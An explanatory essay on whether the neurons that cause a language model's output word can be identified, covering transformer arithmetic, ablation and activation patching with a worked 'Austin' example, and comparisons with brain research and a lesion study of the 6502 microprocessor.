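# Finding the neurons that cause a language model's words

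## How a language model produces a word, and what counts as its cause

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. It produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a simple rule then picks one. Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that dates from 2017. Much of a transformer consists of neurons, units whose value at each point in the text is a single number. They are named after brain cells but have little else in common with them. Anyone with a copy of the model can read and change these numbers while it runs.

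Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and they have not settled whether one can identify the neurons that caused a language model to produce a particular word. Some think the causes are too spread out to name, as they may be in a brain. Others look for the causes in learned features, which are patterns of activity that can run across many neurons. A third group holds that the neurons themselves are the right units. The disagreement is partly about how the model's arithmetic works and partly about what "cause" means for such a machine.

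### From prompt to token

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued it with "Austin". Neither "Texas" nor "Austin" occurs in the prompt. A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

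The model first splits the prompt into tokens (say one for each of the eight words) and looks up a vector for each, a list of numbers that training has settled. From then on every position in the text has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, to which each layer of the network adds its output. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream r after layer i is

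r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

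Attention moves information from one position to another. Each attention block has several heads, which work in parallel. At the position of "is", a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It forms the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies the sum by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". A head with a weight of 0.8 on "Dallas" would mostly add a transformed copy of the stream at "Dallas", which by that stage may include something about Texas. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate computations, with separate matrices, determine where a head takes information from and what it takes.

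The MLP block works on each position by itself, and the neurons are in this block.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and takes its dot product with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. Under the greedy rule, the model outputs the token with the highest probability, so explaining why it produced "Austin" means explaining why "Austin" had the highest logit. Other rules draw a token at random according to the probabilities. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

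### The arithmetic of one neuron

In the original transformer, a neuron compared its input with one learned pattern by taking the dot product of the stream with a weight vector, then replaced a negative result with zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested designs in which each neuron multiplies two such dot products. The designs performed better, but Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, became standard, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

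Let x be the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step. For a single SwiGLU neuron,

activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

contribution = activation × output vector

The words "gate" and "up" come from the usual names of the weight matrices, which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) gives as gate, up and down projection. Each neuron has one column in the gate matrix, one column in the up matrix and one row in the down matrix, which is its output vector. All three are fixed once training ends, and only x varies with the text.

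Suppose gate · x is 2 and up · x is 1.5 at the position of "is". SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64, and the neuron adds 2.64 times its output vector to the stream. If up · x were −1.5, the activation would be −2.64 and the neuron would push the stream in the opposite direction, which the older kind could not do. If gate · x were −4, SiLU would give −0.07 and the neuron would be nearly off.

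An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The stream is also a sum, and a token's logit is the dot product of the stream's final state with that token's vector. So each neuron at the final position adds to a token's logit its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the token's vector. If a neuron's activation is 2.64 and its dot product is 0.38 for "Austin" and −0.57 for "Dallas", it adds 1.0 to the logit of "Austin" and subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "Dallas".

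This calculation has two limitations. The rescaling before the logits depends on the size of the whole stream, which shifts a little whenever any one term changes, so researchers usually treat the scale as a constant. More seriously, the direct figure leaves out the effects that a neuron in an early layer has through later layers. Later neurons take its contribution as part of their x, and attention heads may carry it to other positions.

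Researchers use the word "neuron" differently. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for numbers that come out of a function, such as SiLU, that acts on each number separately. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, also use it for any single entry of a layer's output. The reason for the narrower sense is that a single entry of the residual stream has no special standing. One could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust every matrix that connects to it, and the model would be the same with different numbers in every entry. This doesn't work for MLP activations, because SiLU acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

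Attention heads contain no neurons in the narrower sense, yet the model's next word depends on them, because the stream at "is" starts with no information about Dallas. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. At best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", so it would continue the Dallas prompt exactly as it continues any other text that ends in "is".

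*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of how attention heads and neurons work together. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a single neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Without the head, the neuron would receive only half of its input. A correct list of neurons can therefore still leave out something the word depended on, in this case the attention head.

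### Changing one thing

Mueller and colleagues take their definition of cause from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. By this definition, a neuron's activation caused "Austin" if the model would have produced another word given the same prompt but a different activation. For most events, nobody can directly check what would have happened without the cause, but a researcher can check this in a language model by running it again with the same prompt and weights, overwriting that one activation, and letting the rest of the computation proceed.

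This is an intervention, and the usual notation for it is do(z = z′), meaning that someone sets unit z to the value z′ regardless of what the model would have computed. If m is some measure of the output, the effect of the unit is

effect = m(normal run) − m(run with do(z = z′))

Lewis later widened the definition to include influence on how or when an event happens, as well as whether it happens. The equivalent in a network is to measure how much the scores change, even if the word stays the same.

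Observing a neuron without changing its value can mislead researchers about its effects. A neuron might take a high value in every text about Texas and have no effect on the next token, because nothing later in the network uses that value. Trott makes the same point about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect, say, a word's part of speech from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

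The comparison also requires that two runs agree when nobody has changed anything. The same inputs on the same machine do give exactly the same numbers, but users of hosted services get varying answers even under the greedy rule. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which numbers are added. That order can change the result because computers round as they add, so (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0 while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A researcher who controls the machine can keep the batch size constant.

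### "Austin" rather than what?

The explanation for why the model produced "Austin" depends on which alternative we compare it with. The model might have repeated "Dallas" from the prompt, named another Texan city such as "Houston", or named the capital of another state, such as "Sacramento". A neuron that raises the logits of all state capitals equally helps explain why the model produced "Austin" rather than "Houston", but not why it produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". A neuron that equally raises the logits of everything Texan helps explain the choice over "Sacramento", but not over "Houston". Ferrando and colleagues trace this contrastive question, why the model produced one token instead of a specific other, to work by Yin and Neubig in 2022.

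The corresponding measure is the logit margin, which is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of the chosen alternative. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to other measures, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it. Both call it the "logit difference". A single logit has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The margin avoids this problem because the added amounts cancel. It also suits the network's structure, because contributions to the stream add up and so do their direct effects on the margin.

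Suppose the neuron with activation 2.64 is in the last layer, so nothing later responds to it, and we treat the final rescaling as constant. The logits might then be as follows.

| | "Austin" | "Dallas" | "Houston" | Margin over "Dallas" | Margin over "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 14.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| The neuron's contribution | +1.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 | 0 |
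| Run without the neuron | 13.0 | 13.5 | 9.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the margin between them. A margin of 2.0 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, so "Austin" has 88% of the two tokens' combined probability and "Dallas" has 12%. Removing the neuron's contribution of 2.5 changes the margin to −0.5, which lowers "Austin" to 38%, and the model now outputs "Dallas".

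The neuron was a cause of "Austin" rather than "Dallas" by the counterfactual test. It did not affect the margin between "Austin" and "Houston", because it raised both logits equally. More than half of its effect on the margin between "Austin" and "Dallas" came from lowering "Dallas", which a search for neurons that raise "Austin" would have missed. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately as well as the margin.

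Whether removing the neuron changes the word depends on the starting margin. Had the margin been 6.0, removing the same 2.5 would have left 3.5, and the share of "Austin" would have fallen only from 99.8% to 97%. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, and that a yes-or-no measure can credit whichever component happens to push the total past the threshold. The test also misses causes in cases of overdetermination, where two units are each enough to produce the word, so removing either one alone changes nothing.

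### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution by replacing its activation with another number. The run in the table used zero ablation, the simplest kind, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation normally stays well away from zero, setting it to zero may put later layers in a state that ordinary text never produces. Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average activation over many texts, and resampling uses its activation on another input.

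The choice of replacement value can change whether a neuron counts as a cause. Suppose the neuron's average activation is 2.0. Mean ablation then lowers its activation by only 0.64, the margin over "Dallas" falls from 2.0 to about 1.4, and "Austin" is still the most likely word, with a probability of 80%. Zero ablation measures the neuron's whole contribution, while mean ablation measures only the part due to its above-average activation on this prompt. Both results are correct, so a researcher who reports whether a neuron caused a word has to say which replacement they used.

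In patching, the researcher chooses where the new value comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a procedure that starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs the destination prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones, and compares the outputs. Lindsey and colleagues provide a prompt that pairs well with the Dallas one. It is the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", so the right answer is "Sacramento". Copying one neuron's activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run shows how much that neuron affects the margin of "Austin" over "Sacramento".

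A patching experiment can find only neurons whose values differ between its two prompts. If both prompts call for a capital, a neuron that promotes the names of capitals has roughly the same value on each, so patching it has almost no effect, even if the word depends heavily on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of prompts matters with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark.

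The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the activations they replace were necessary, by checking whether the answer breaks. Copying activations from the original run into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. In the invented "Nobel Peace" case, with random words as the altered prompt, the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words all pass the test of necessity, but only the neuron passes the test of sufficiency, because its saved activation already contains the result of every earlier step.

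Each intervention costs a run of the model, which adds up when the units are many. Attribution scores are a cheaper estimate. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation is the rate at which the margin changes as the activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for all units together. Then

attribution score = (activation − replacement value) × gradient

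For the last-layer neuron, the gradient is 0.38 + 0.57 = 0.95, and 2.64 × 0.95 gives the 2.5 in the table. The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly with the neuron's activation. This is often false for neurons in earlier layers, whose effects pass through further SiLU functions and attention weights. The margin may have levelled off at the actual activation, so that the gradient is close to zero even though setting the neuron to zero would change the margin a lot. Integrated gradients, one of the two methods in Arora and colleagues, addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the replacement value and the actual one. Their other method, RelP, treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for the given input and needs only one backward pass. Both methods give estimates, and Arora and colleagues test the units they select by ablating them in the original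 model.

### Full access without an explanation

A researcher with these tools has better access to a language model than anyone has to a brain. One could print out every operation between the prompt and "Austin", and the printout would be a complete causal account. Mueller and colleagues likewise treat the network's computation as the full causal graph from input to output. But few people would accept the printout as an answer to why the model produced "Austin".

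Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems in which every causal relation is known, yet tracing their operations does not answer the questions people have about them, such as whether a model treats different groups fairly. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* adds that a model's numbers are little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

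Part of the trouble is that the printout includes every operation. It gives as much space to an operation that made no difference as to one that decided the word, and it would be just as long if the word had been "Dallas". It also covers only one run, so it doesn't show which steps would recur with "Oakland" in the prompt and which are specific to this sentence.

The Stanford post has a small example of what an explanation adds to knowing a network's weights. A network with three hidden neurons takes in three numbers and outputs their sum. Its weights are all known, but someone still has to come up with a hypothesis about how it does the addition. One hypothesis is that it first adds the first two numbers and stores the subtotal in one particular neuron. The subtotal would be 4 for the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, copying that neuron's activation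 from the second run into the first should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, and agreement on all inputs would establish it.

For "Austin", the matching proposal is that something inside the model represents Texas. This could be a single neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction that spans many neurons, as one would expect under superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons. Researchers have to choose one of these units before any intervention can test the proposal.

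## The view that a word's causes are too spread out to name, and the comparison with the brain

The case against choosing single neurons is older than language models. In the 1980s, researchers who called themselves connectionists built small neural networks as models of human thought, and they had to decide what each unit stood for. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that concepts are "complex patterns of activity over many units", with each unit taking part in many patterns. He rejected the simplest answer, that each unit stands for one concept, as a word does.

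Smolensky started from the fact that a unit only adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. If each unit stood for a whole concept, activity could spread from one concept to its associates. That might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar. Smolensky concluded that because the units' operations are so simple, what they stand for must be more complicated. In one of his examples, a network that turned English verbs into their past tense represented "go" as a large pattern over very fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A list of the units that produced "went" would presumably have been long.

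Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, took the argument further with a small network of sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither was in the training set. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the second corresponded to the extra statement. They concluded that, although we can ask whether a detective drew a conclusion from one belief or from another, "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether this network's representation of a particular statement helped to cause an answer.

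This argument depends on the claim that when representations share the same units and connections, all of them must be active whenever one is. A published reply, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, gives a counterexample to that claim.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to stored statements, not to hidden units. The network has only four hidden units, and anyone could set each to zero in turn to see which answers change. So it is possible to find out which hidden units led the network to accept "Dogs have fur", even if there is no fact about which stored belief did.

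### Unknown causes, long lists and wrong levels

People who call language models opaque may mean that nobody yet knows what caused a word, that no short statement of the cause exists, or that neurons are the wrong level for describing it. These claims need different evidence. Research could disprove the first as soon as next year, but it could not produce a short explanation if none exists.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, claims only that nobody knows at a precise level why a model summarising a document "chooses certain words over others". He compares training a model to growing a plant, where people control the conditions but not the exact form that results. But he also bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would reliably find a wide range of problems in a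 model. Even in 2025 the ignorance was not total, since the essay describes how researchers traced the answer "Austin" through an intermediate step for Texas. Anthropic's researchers had traced only a small number of such cases, and by hand.

Bowman (2023) goes further in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, writing that no technique in early 2023 could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. Bowman also gave a reason to expect this to last. A large model has hundreds of billions of connections and uses some of them many times on a single piece of text, so a precise explanation of its behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". Several methods had seemed to give insight into models, Bowman added, until other researchers showed that they were badly misleading.

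*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest argument that no short explanation of a model's behaviour exists. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. The commentary quotes a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly said that if simple rules could detect pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long before. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.

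This is a good argument against a short account of everything a model would do, but it does not rule out a short account of why the model produced one word. Similarly, one sentence about a closed bridge may explain why a particular bus was late, even though no paragraph could summarise a city's traffic. Hinton's point is also about a general rule for all images, and it leaves open whether someone could briefly explain why a network found a pedestrian in a particular image.

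Whether a word's causes can be named one by one depends on how the contributions are distributed across neurons. Suppose that "Austin" beats "Dallas" by a logit margin of 2.0. If three neurons supply 1.8 of it, naming those three explains most of the result. If 20,000 neurons supply 0.0001 each, the causes would be too spread out to name, because removing any one neuron makes no visible difference and the top hundred account for only half a percent of the margin. Researchers have to measure the contributions to find out which case holds for a given word.

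A long list of neurons could still have a short description. For example, the 20,000 neurons might all write to the same direction in the residual stream, and that direction might stand for Texas. AI Frontiers' commentary recommends studying models at the level of patterns of activity across many neurons, and compares them to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following molecules. It cites the finding that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them. If such patterns are the right level, they may provide the short descriptions that, according to the compression argument, may not exist.

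Smolensky's position avoids this difficulty by assigning concepts to patterns and exact laws to single units. Descriptions in terms of concepts are possible, but they will be incomplete, informal or approximate. On this view, "the model represented Texas" may be a true and useful explanation of "Austin" even if some details are wrong. A reader would learn very little from a complete list of neurons, although it would be exact. A distributed representation also does not by itself make neurons the wrong place to look for causes. Researchers disagree about how distributed the representations are. Amodei reports that the vast majority of neurons his company examined mixed many unrelated words and concepts, while researchers who defend neurons as the right units think most neurons are readable.

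### What brain experiments can show about causes

The comparison with the brain gives the view much of its appeal. AI Frontiers' commentary points out that few psychologists try to explain what a person does by adding up the contribution of every brain cell. But neuroscientists do study single cells and small regions, and each of their main methods supports a different kind of causal claim.

The most common method is recording, in which an electrode next to a brain cell picks up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that the cell sends to others. If the cell spikes more whenever a person sees a face, its activity carries information about faces. But the recording looks much the same whether the cell is recognising the face, supplying something that other cells need in order to recognise it, or receiving the result.

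Researchers use lesions, which are damage from injury, surgery or an experiment, to test whether a part of the brain is necessary for an ability. If the ability disappears with the part, it depended on that part in some way. If the ability survives or returns, it may still have depended on the part before the damage, because other regions can take over the work of a damaged one.

Electrical stimulation tests whether activity in a part of the brain is enough to produce an effect. A current from an electrode usually excites an unknown set of cells around the tip, and the effect can vary with what the animal is doing. In *Local Neuronal Responses to Intracortical Microstimulation in Rats' Barrel Cortex*, Butovas and Schwarz (2022) sent single pulses into the area that processes touch from a rat's whiskers. The response of the surrounding tissue began the same way each time, but its overall course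 depended on whether the rat was moving its whiskers.

In optogenetics, experimenters give a particular type of cell a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switch these cells on or off with light. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* gives an example from rodents, in which activating certain cells in the central amygdala makes the animal freeze as if afraid. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist interviewed for the article, says these cells cause freezing only because of how other cells respond to them. The strengths of the connections and the thresholds of the receiving cells are causes too, and the neuroscientist Peter Tse calls them criterial causes. An animal that has learned to approach at the sound of a tone can later learn to avoid the same tone. The auditory cortex sends the same signal both times, but its effect reverses because the criteria have changed.

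A language model's weights play the role of these criteria. A neuron's activation raises the score of "Austin" only because of the neuron's output vector and the weights of the later components that read the stream. A researcher can look up every one of these weights. Aliya Rumana, a philosopher in the same discussion, notes that neuroscientists rarely have fine enough control to alter a cell's response criteria directly. They mostly infer the criteria by changing the task and watching how the cell responds.

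### Brain cells and words

Some recordings seem to show that the brain doesn't spread its concepts out at all. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. The participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Of the 132 units (single cells or small clusters of cells) that responded to at least one picture, 51 responded to the same person or thing across very different pictures.

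The most famous of these cells responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain*, it was really responding to Rachel, the character Aniston plays in *Friends*. Other participants had cells that responded to Halle Berry or Luke Skywalker. Quian Quiroga calls these concept cells. They resemble the "grandmother cell" that Jerry Lettvin of MIT imagined in the late 1960s, a single cell that stands for one's grandmother.

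A person probably has more than one cell for Aniston. The electrodes reached a tiny fraction of the cells in the region, and if only one of them had stood for her, the researchers would almost certainly have missed it. Many cells probably respond to each familiar person, and each cell probably responds to other things that the researchers did not show. The experiment also did not test causes, because the researchers did not silence the cell to see whether the patient still recognised Aniston.

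*Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the question of what causes a word. The five participants were awake during surgery to implant a deep brain stimulator. The surgeons' route to the implant site passed through a part of the left prefrontal cortex that helps to plan words, where the researchers briefly inserted a thin probe with hundreds of recording sites. They recorded 272 brain cells while the participants produced 4,263 words. The task prompted these words without playing them aloud first, so the participants were not just repeating sounds.

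In the half second before a word, the activity of 127 of the cells (46.7%) carried information about its phonemes, the individual speech sounds. Of these, 56 (20.6% of all the cells) were tuned to particular kinds of phoneme, such as those made by closing the lips. Sixty-eight cells reflected specific syllables, and 31 responded differently to words with a prefix or suffix. Of the 90 cells that were selective for any of these features, 46 carried information about more than one. A decoder that used the activity of all the cells predicted the phonemes of words outside its training data with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

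These results fit Smolensky's picture fairly well, since single cells carried some information and took part in several patterns. A cell's selectivity also depended on the task. When three of the participants listened to words, 37 of the 126 cells recorded were selective for phonemes, but only 10 cells were selective both in listening and in planning. Cells that were active both in planning a word and in saying it differed in their joint activity between the two. The five patterns that captured 98.4% of the variation in this activity during planning captured only 11.9% during speech.

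A more recent study, *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, also found plans spread across many cells. Its two participants had implants intended to restore speech. Before they attempted a sequence of sounds, the activity of these cells together represented several upcoming phonemes, and the plan for a whole word combined the patterns for its parts.

Neither study shows why a person says one word and not another. Khanna and colleagues did not alter activity in the brain, so some of the cells may have reflected a plan produced by other cells. They also studied the sounds of words, not how speakers retrieve a word by its meaning. The equivalent for a language model would be to find neurons that carry information about the spelling of "Austin" without learning why the model answered with the capital of Texas.

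The evidence that a single brain cell can cause behaviour comes from rats. Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when they detected a weak current in the whisker area of the cortex, then used a fine glass electrode to make one cell fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation. On average, the single cell induced a response in about 5% of trials, though the effect varied greatly from cell to cell. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) cites several such findings, including effects on movement and on the state of the whole brain, as evidence against the long-standing belief that one cortical cell makes almost no difference.

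So a single cell can be a cause even though the brain's activity is distributed. But stimulation shows only what a cell can do when someone forces it to fire, not that rats ordinarily use that cell to feel a touch. The results are also hard to explain if the cell simply activates the others. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, the chance of a response depends little on how long or how strongly experimenters stimulate the cell, and a great deal on whether the stimulation is regular or irregular. An explanation has to include how the rest of the network reacts to the cell.

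Researchers have also begun to use language models to test explanations of whole language areas. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes a method called generative causal testing, which starts from a statistical model that predicts how a small patch of cortex will respond to text. The researchers find the phrases with the highest predicted response, and a language model summarises them in a few words, such as "food preparation". The language model then writes new stories that should activate the patch if the summary is correct, and people read the stories in a brain scanner.

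In three participants, the stories reliably produced more activity in the target areas than other text did. The method also separated three neighbouring areas that scientists had often treated as interchangeable because they all respond to places. One of them, the retrosplenial cortex, responds more to names such as "Tokyo" than to locations in general. In the prefrontal cortex, the researchers found tiny regions for dialogue, for clock times and for measurements such as "50 feet".

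The researchers chose the text, and changing it changed the activity, so the experiment supports causal claims about what makes a region active. They did not alter the region itself, so the results do not show what its activity causes, or whether a person would understand "50 feet" less well without the region that responds to it.

### The microprocessor study

All of these experiments have limited access to the brain. To test whether better instruments would solve the problem, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a system to which they had complete access. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose variants ran the Apple I and the Atari games console, as if it were a brain. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, and written a simulator that reproduced the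 state of every transistor at every moment. Since engineers understand the chip completely, Jonas and Kording could compare what the methods of neuroscience found with how the chip actually works.

As the chip's "behaviours", they chose three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, started each game, and checked whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame. Damage to 1,560 of the transistors stopped all three games, damage to 200 stopped two, and damage to 186 stopped exactly one. The remaining 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

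A neuroscientist who found a brain cell that an animal needed for one behaviour and no others would be inclined to say the cell was specialised for that behaviour. By the same reasoning, the 186 transistors would include some specialised for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use.

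Suppose a damaged transistor makes an adder give the wrong result only for certain pairs of numbers. If Donkey Kong adds such a pair while starting up and the other two games do not, the damage will stop only Donkey Kong. The transistor does the same job in all three games, and a fourth game might need it too. So whether a transistor appears specific to one game depends partly on which games the experimenters chose.

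The experiment identified real causes. Damaging any one of the 186 transistors stopped the game from starting, so by the counterfactual test the normal working of each was a cause of the first frame. The mistake is to infer from "this game needs the transistor" that "the transistor is for this game". The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose ablating a neuron stops a model from answering "Austin" to a prompt about Dallas, but the model still answers "Sacramento" to the matching prompt about Oakland. The neuron may have something to do with Texas, or it may do something general that, of the two prompts, only the Dallas one needed.

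The design of the experiment made the mistake easier to make, because it tested only whether the game's first frame appeared, and starting a game involves many operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been doing the same calculation at every step.

Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to particular sights. None of the five that Jonas and Kording display was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also tried Granger causality, a statistical technique that treats one signal as a cause of another if its past helps predict the other's future. It detected some real connections, such as the instruction decoder's influence on the status bits, but missed an obvious one in Pitfall, from the accumulator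 to the registers. A technique that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals did recover the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but knowing that these signals exist is still far from knowing how the chip computes.

Electrical engineering students learn a short, satisfying explanation of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It might then add the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers, and keep the result. This explanation describes registers and adders and hardly mentions individual transistors. The example shows that the three claims about opacity are distinct, since researchers with complete data failed to find a short explanation that existed at a higher level than the one at which they did their lesions.

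This doesn't show that a short explanation exists for brains or language models. A small team of engineers designed the chip out of separate modules because people had to be able to build and check it. Evolution and training don't have that constraint, and Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalising from processors to brains. Their study matches language models more closely than brains in one respect, since researchers can read and alter every part of a model, as they could with the chip.

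### Why a wiring diagram is not an explanation

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 biological neurons in its more common sex, and biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between them in 1986. Destroying just one of these neurons can visibly change how the worm behaves. Even so, the worm's behaviour has been hard to explain, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough.

In *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing*, Fitz, Hagoort and Petersson call a static map of connections "nonexplanatory" by itself, citing a 2012 article by Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm *C. elegans*. A map shows which cells connect, but not how each cell turns its inputs into outputs. It also doesn't show how chemical messengers that diffuse through the tissue change the way whole circuits respond. Because of these messengers, an animal can behave differently from one hour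 to the next with the same wiring.

The microprocessor shows that filling these gaps is only part of the task. Each transistor follows a simple, fully known rule, so the map of the chip was enough to build a simulator that ran real games. Unlike the worm's map, the chip's map made it possible to predict behavior perfectly, but Jonas and Kording still lacked an explanation of that behavior. A language model's weights are like the chip's map, since they come with the exact rule for every neuron.

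### How far the comparison with the brain holds

Brains and language models are both large networks that learned their connections, and no designer assigned a job to each unit. In both, researchers have found some units that respond to one recognisable thing and many that respond to a mix of things. It is therefore reasonable to expect some of the same difficulties in studying them.

The units are very different. A biological neuron sends spikes over time, and the branches that receive its inputs do complex processing of their own. A model's neuron has one number for each token position. Most biological neurons either excite the cells they connect to or inhibit them, but a model's neuron can raise the score of one word and lower that of another at the same time. Signals in the brain also travel in loops, so two regions can influence each other. Within a single step of a transformer, information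 passes through the layers in a fixed order, so a neuron in a later layer cannot influence one in an earlier layer.

The table compares what researchers can do with each system.

| | Human brain | Simulated 6502 chip | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every unit at once | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replay the same moment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set one unit to an exact value | No | Yes, on or off | Yes, to any number |
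| Know each unit's exact rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Know the meaningful parts in advance | Partly, with much dispute | Yes, from engineering | No |

Limited access to neurons is the most obvious difficulty of brain research that disappears in a language model. Khanna and colleagues recorded 272 cells at a single site. The patients' surgery determined that site, so the researchers could not look elsewhere for the cells that caused the word. In a model, researchers can record every neuron in every layer for every token of the prompt, and can record again if the first analysis raises a new question.

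Measurements on a model also contain much less noise than measurements on a brain. A brain never returns to exactly the same state, so neuroscientists repeat a trial many times and average the results. Even then, chance fluctuations can look like a response, as when a scan appeared to show brain activity in a dead salmon. Houweling and Brecht had to compare response rates over many trials to detect the influence of one cell. A model running under controlled conditions does not vary in this way, so even a change of 0.001 in a logit margin is an effect of the intervention, though it may be too small to matter.

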